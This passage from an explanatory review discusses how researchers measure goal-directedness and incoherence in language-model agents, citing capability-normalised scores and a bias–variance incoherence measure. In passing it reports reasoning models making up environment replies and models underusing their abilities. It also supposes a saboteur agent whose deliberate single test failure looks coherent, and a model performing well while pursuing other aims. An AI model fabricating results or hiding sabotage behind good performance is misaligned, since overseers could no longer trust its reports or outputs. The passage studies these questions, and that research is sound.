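Whether the score is informative therefore depends mostly on the choice of target. If the target is a policy's own actions, every policy that picks a fixed action in each situation gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by leaving actions out of the target, and notes that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be largely uninformative. We would need a target that the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

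The target can be in the near future. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal early, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the agent cares about next week.

So far, tests of this score have used a small grid with a cliff. When a larger part of the grid counted as the goal, the optimal policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The always-left mouse shows that the score depends on the observer's choice of target, but two observers who agree on the target and on how the environment works should get the same score.

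### Using abilities toward a given goal

A low score may also mean that an agent is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

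For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. If its ability to measure blocks would have let it reach 19 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as that ability allows.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For instance, they asked it to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, even though no task involved more than five blocks.

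The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Prompting a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what the model was capable of.

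A score below 1 counts against the claim that the model maximizes the height of the tower, but not against the claim that it maximizes something. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly, and if each measurement slightly lowers its utility, stopping early could be optimal. This is the economists' problem of the missing good, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they test only the goal given in the prompt. The models they tested are now old, and they left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

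A high score would also be limited evidence of a model's aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with other aims may still perform well, because doing so is useful to it. Success at a task becomes weaker evidence as the model becomes more capable.

### Variation between attempts

If an agent reliably pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's errors into two parts:

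error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. The measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a program has to pass four tests, and we record each attempt as a list of ones and zeros. A model that always fails only the last test has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. Another model fails one test per attempt, chosen at random. Its average result is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which gives a squared bias of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and a variance of 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Its incoherence is 75%.

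But the second model could be a saboteur whose goal is for exactly one test to fail, no matter which. If we record only the number of tests passed, it passes three every time, and its incoherence drops to 0. High variance is evidence against the steady pursuit of a goal only if the agent would care about the differences we record.

Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Their models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The difficulty of the questions explains only part of this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones.

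Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and variance from 0.5 to 0.2, total error falls from 1.0 to 0.3, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 67%.

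This need not conflict with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a model could rank 500 sentences consistently and still make erratic mistakes over a hundred steps of programming. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

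Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. However, all the tasks for which they calculated incoherence had a known correct result, and they think the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.
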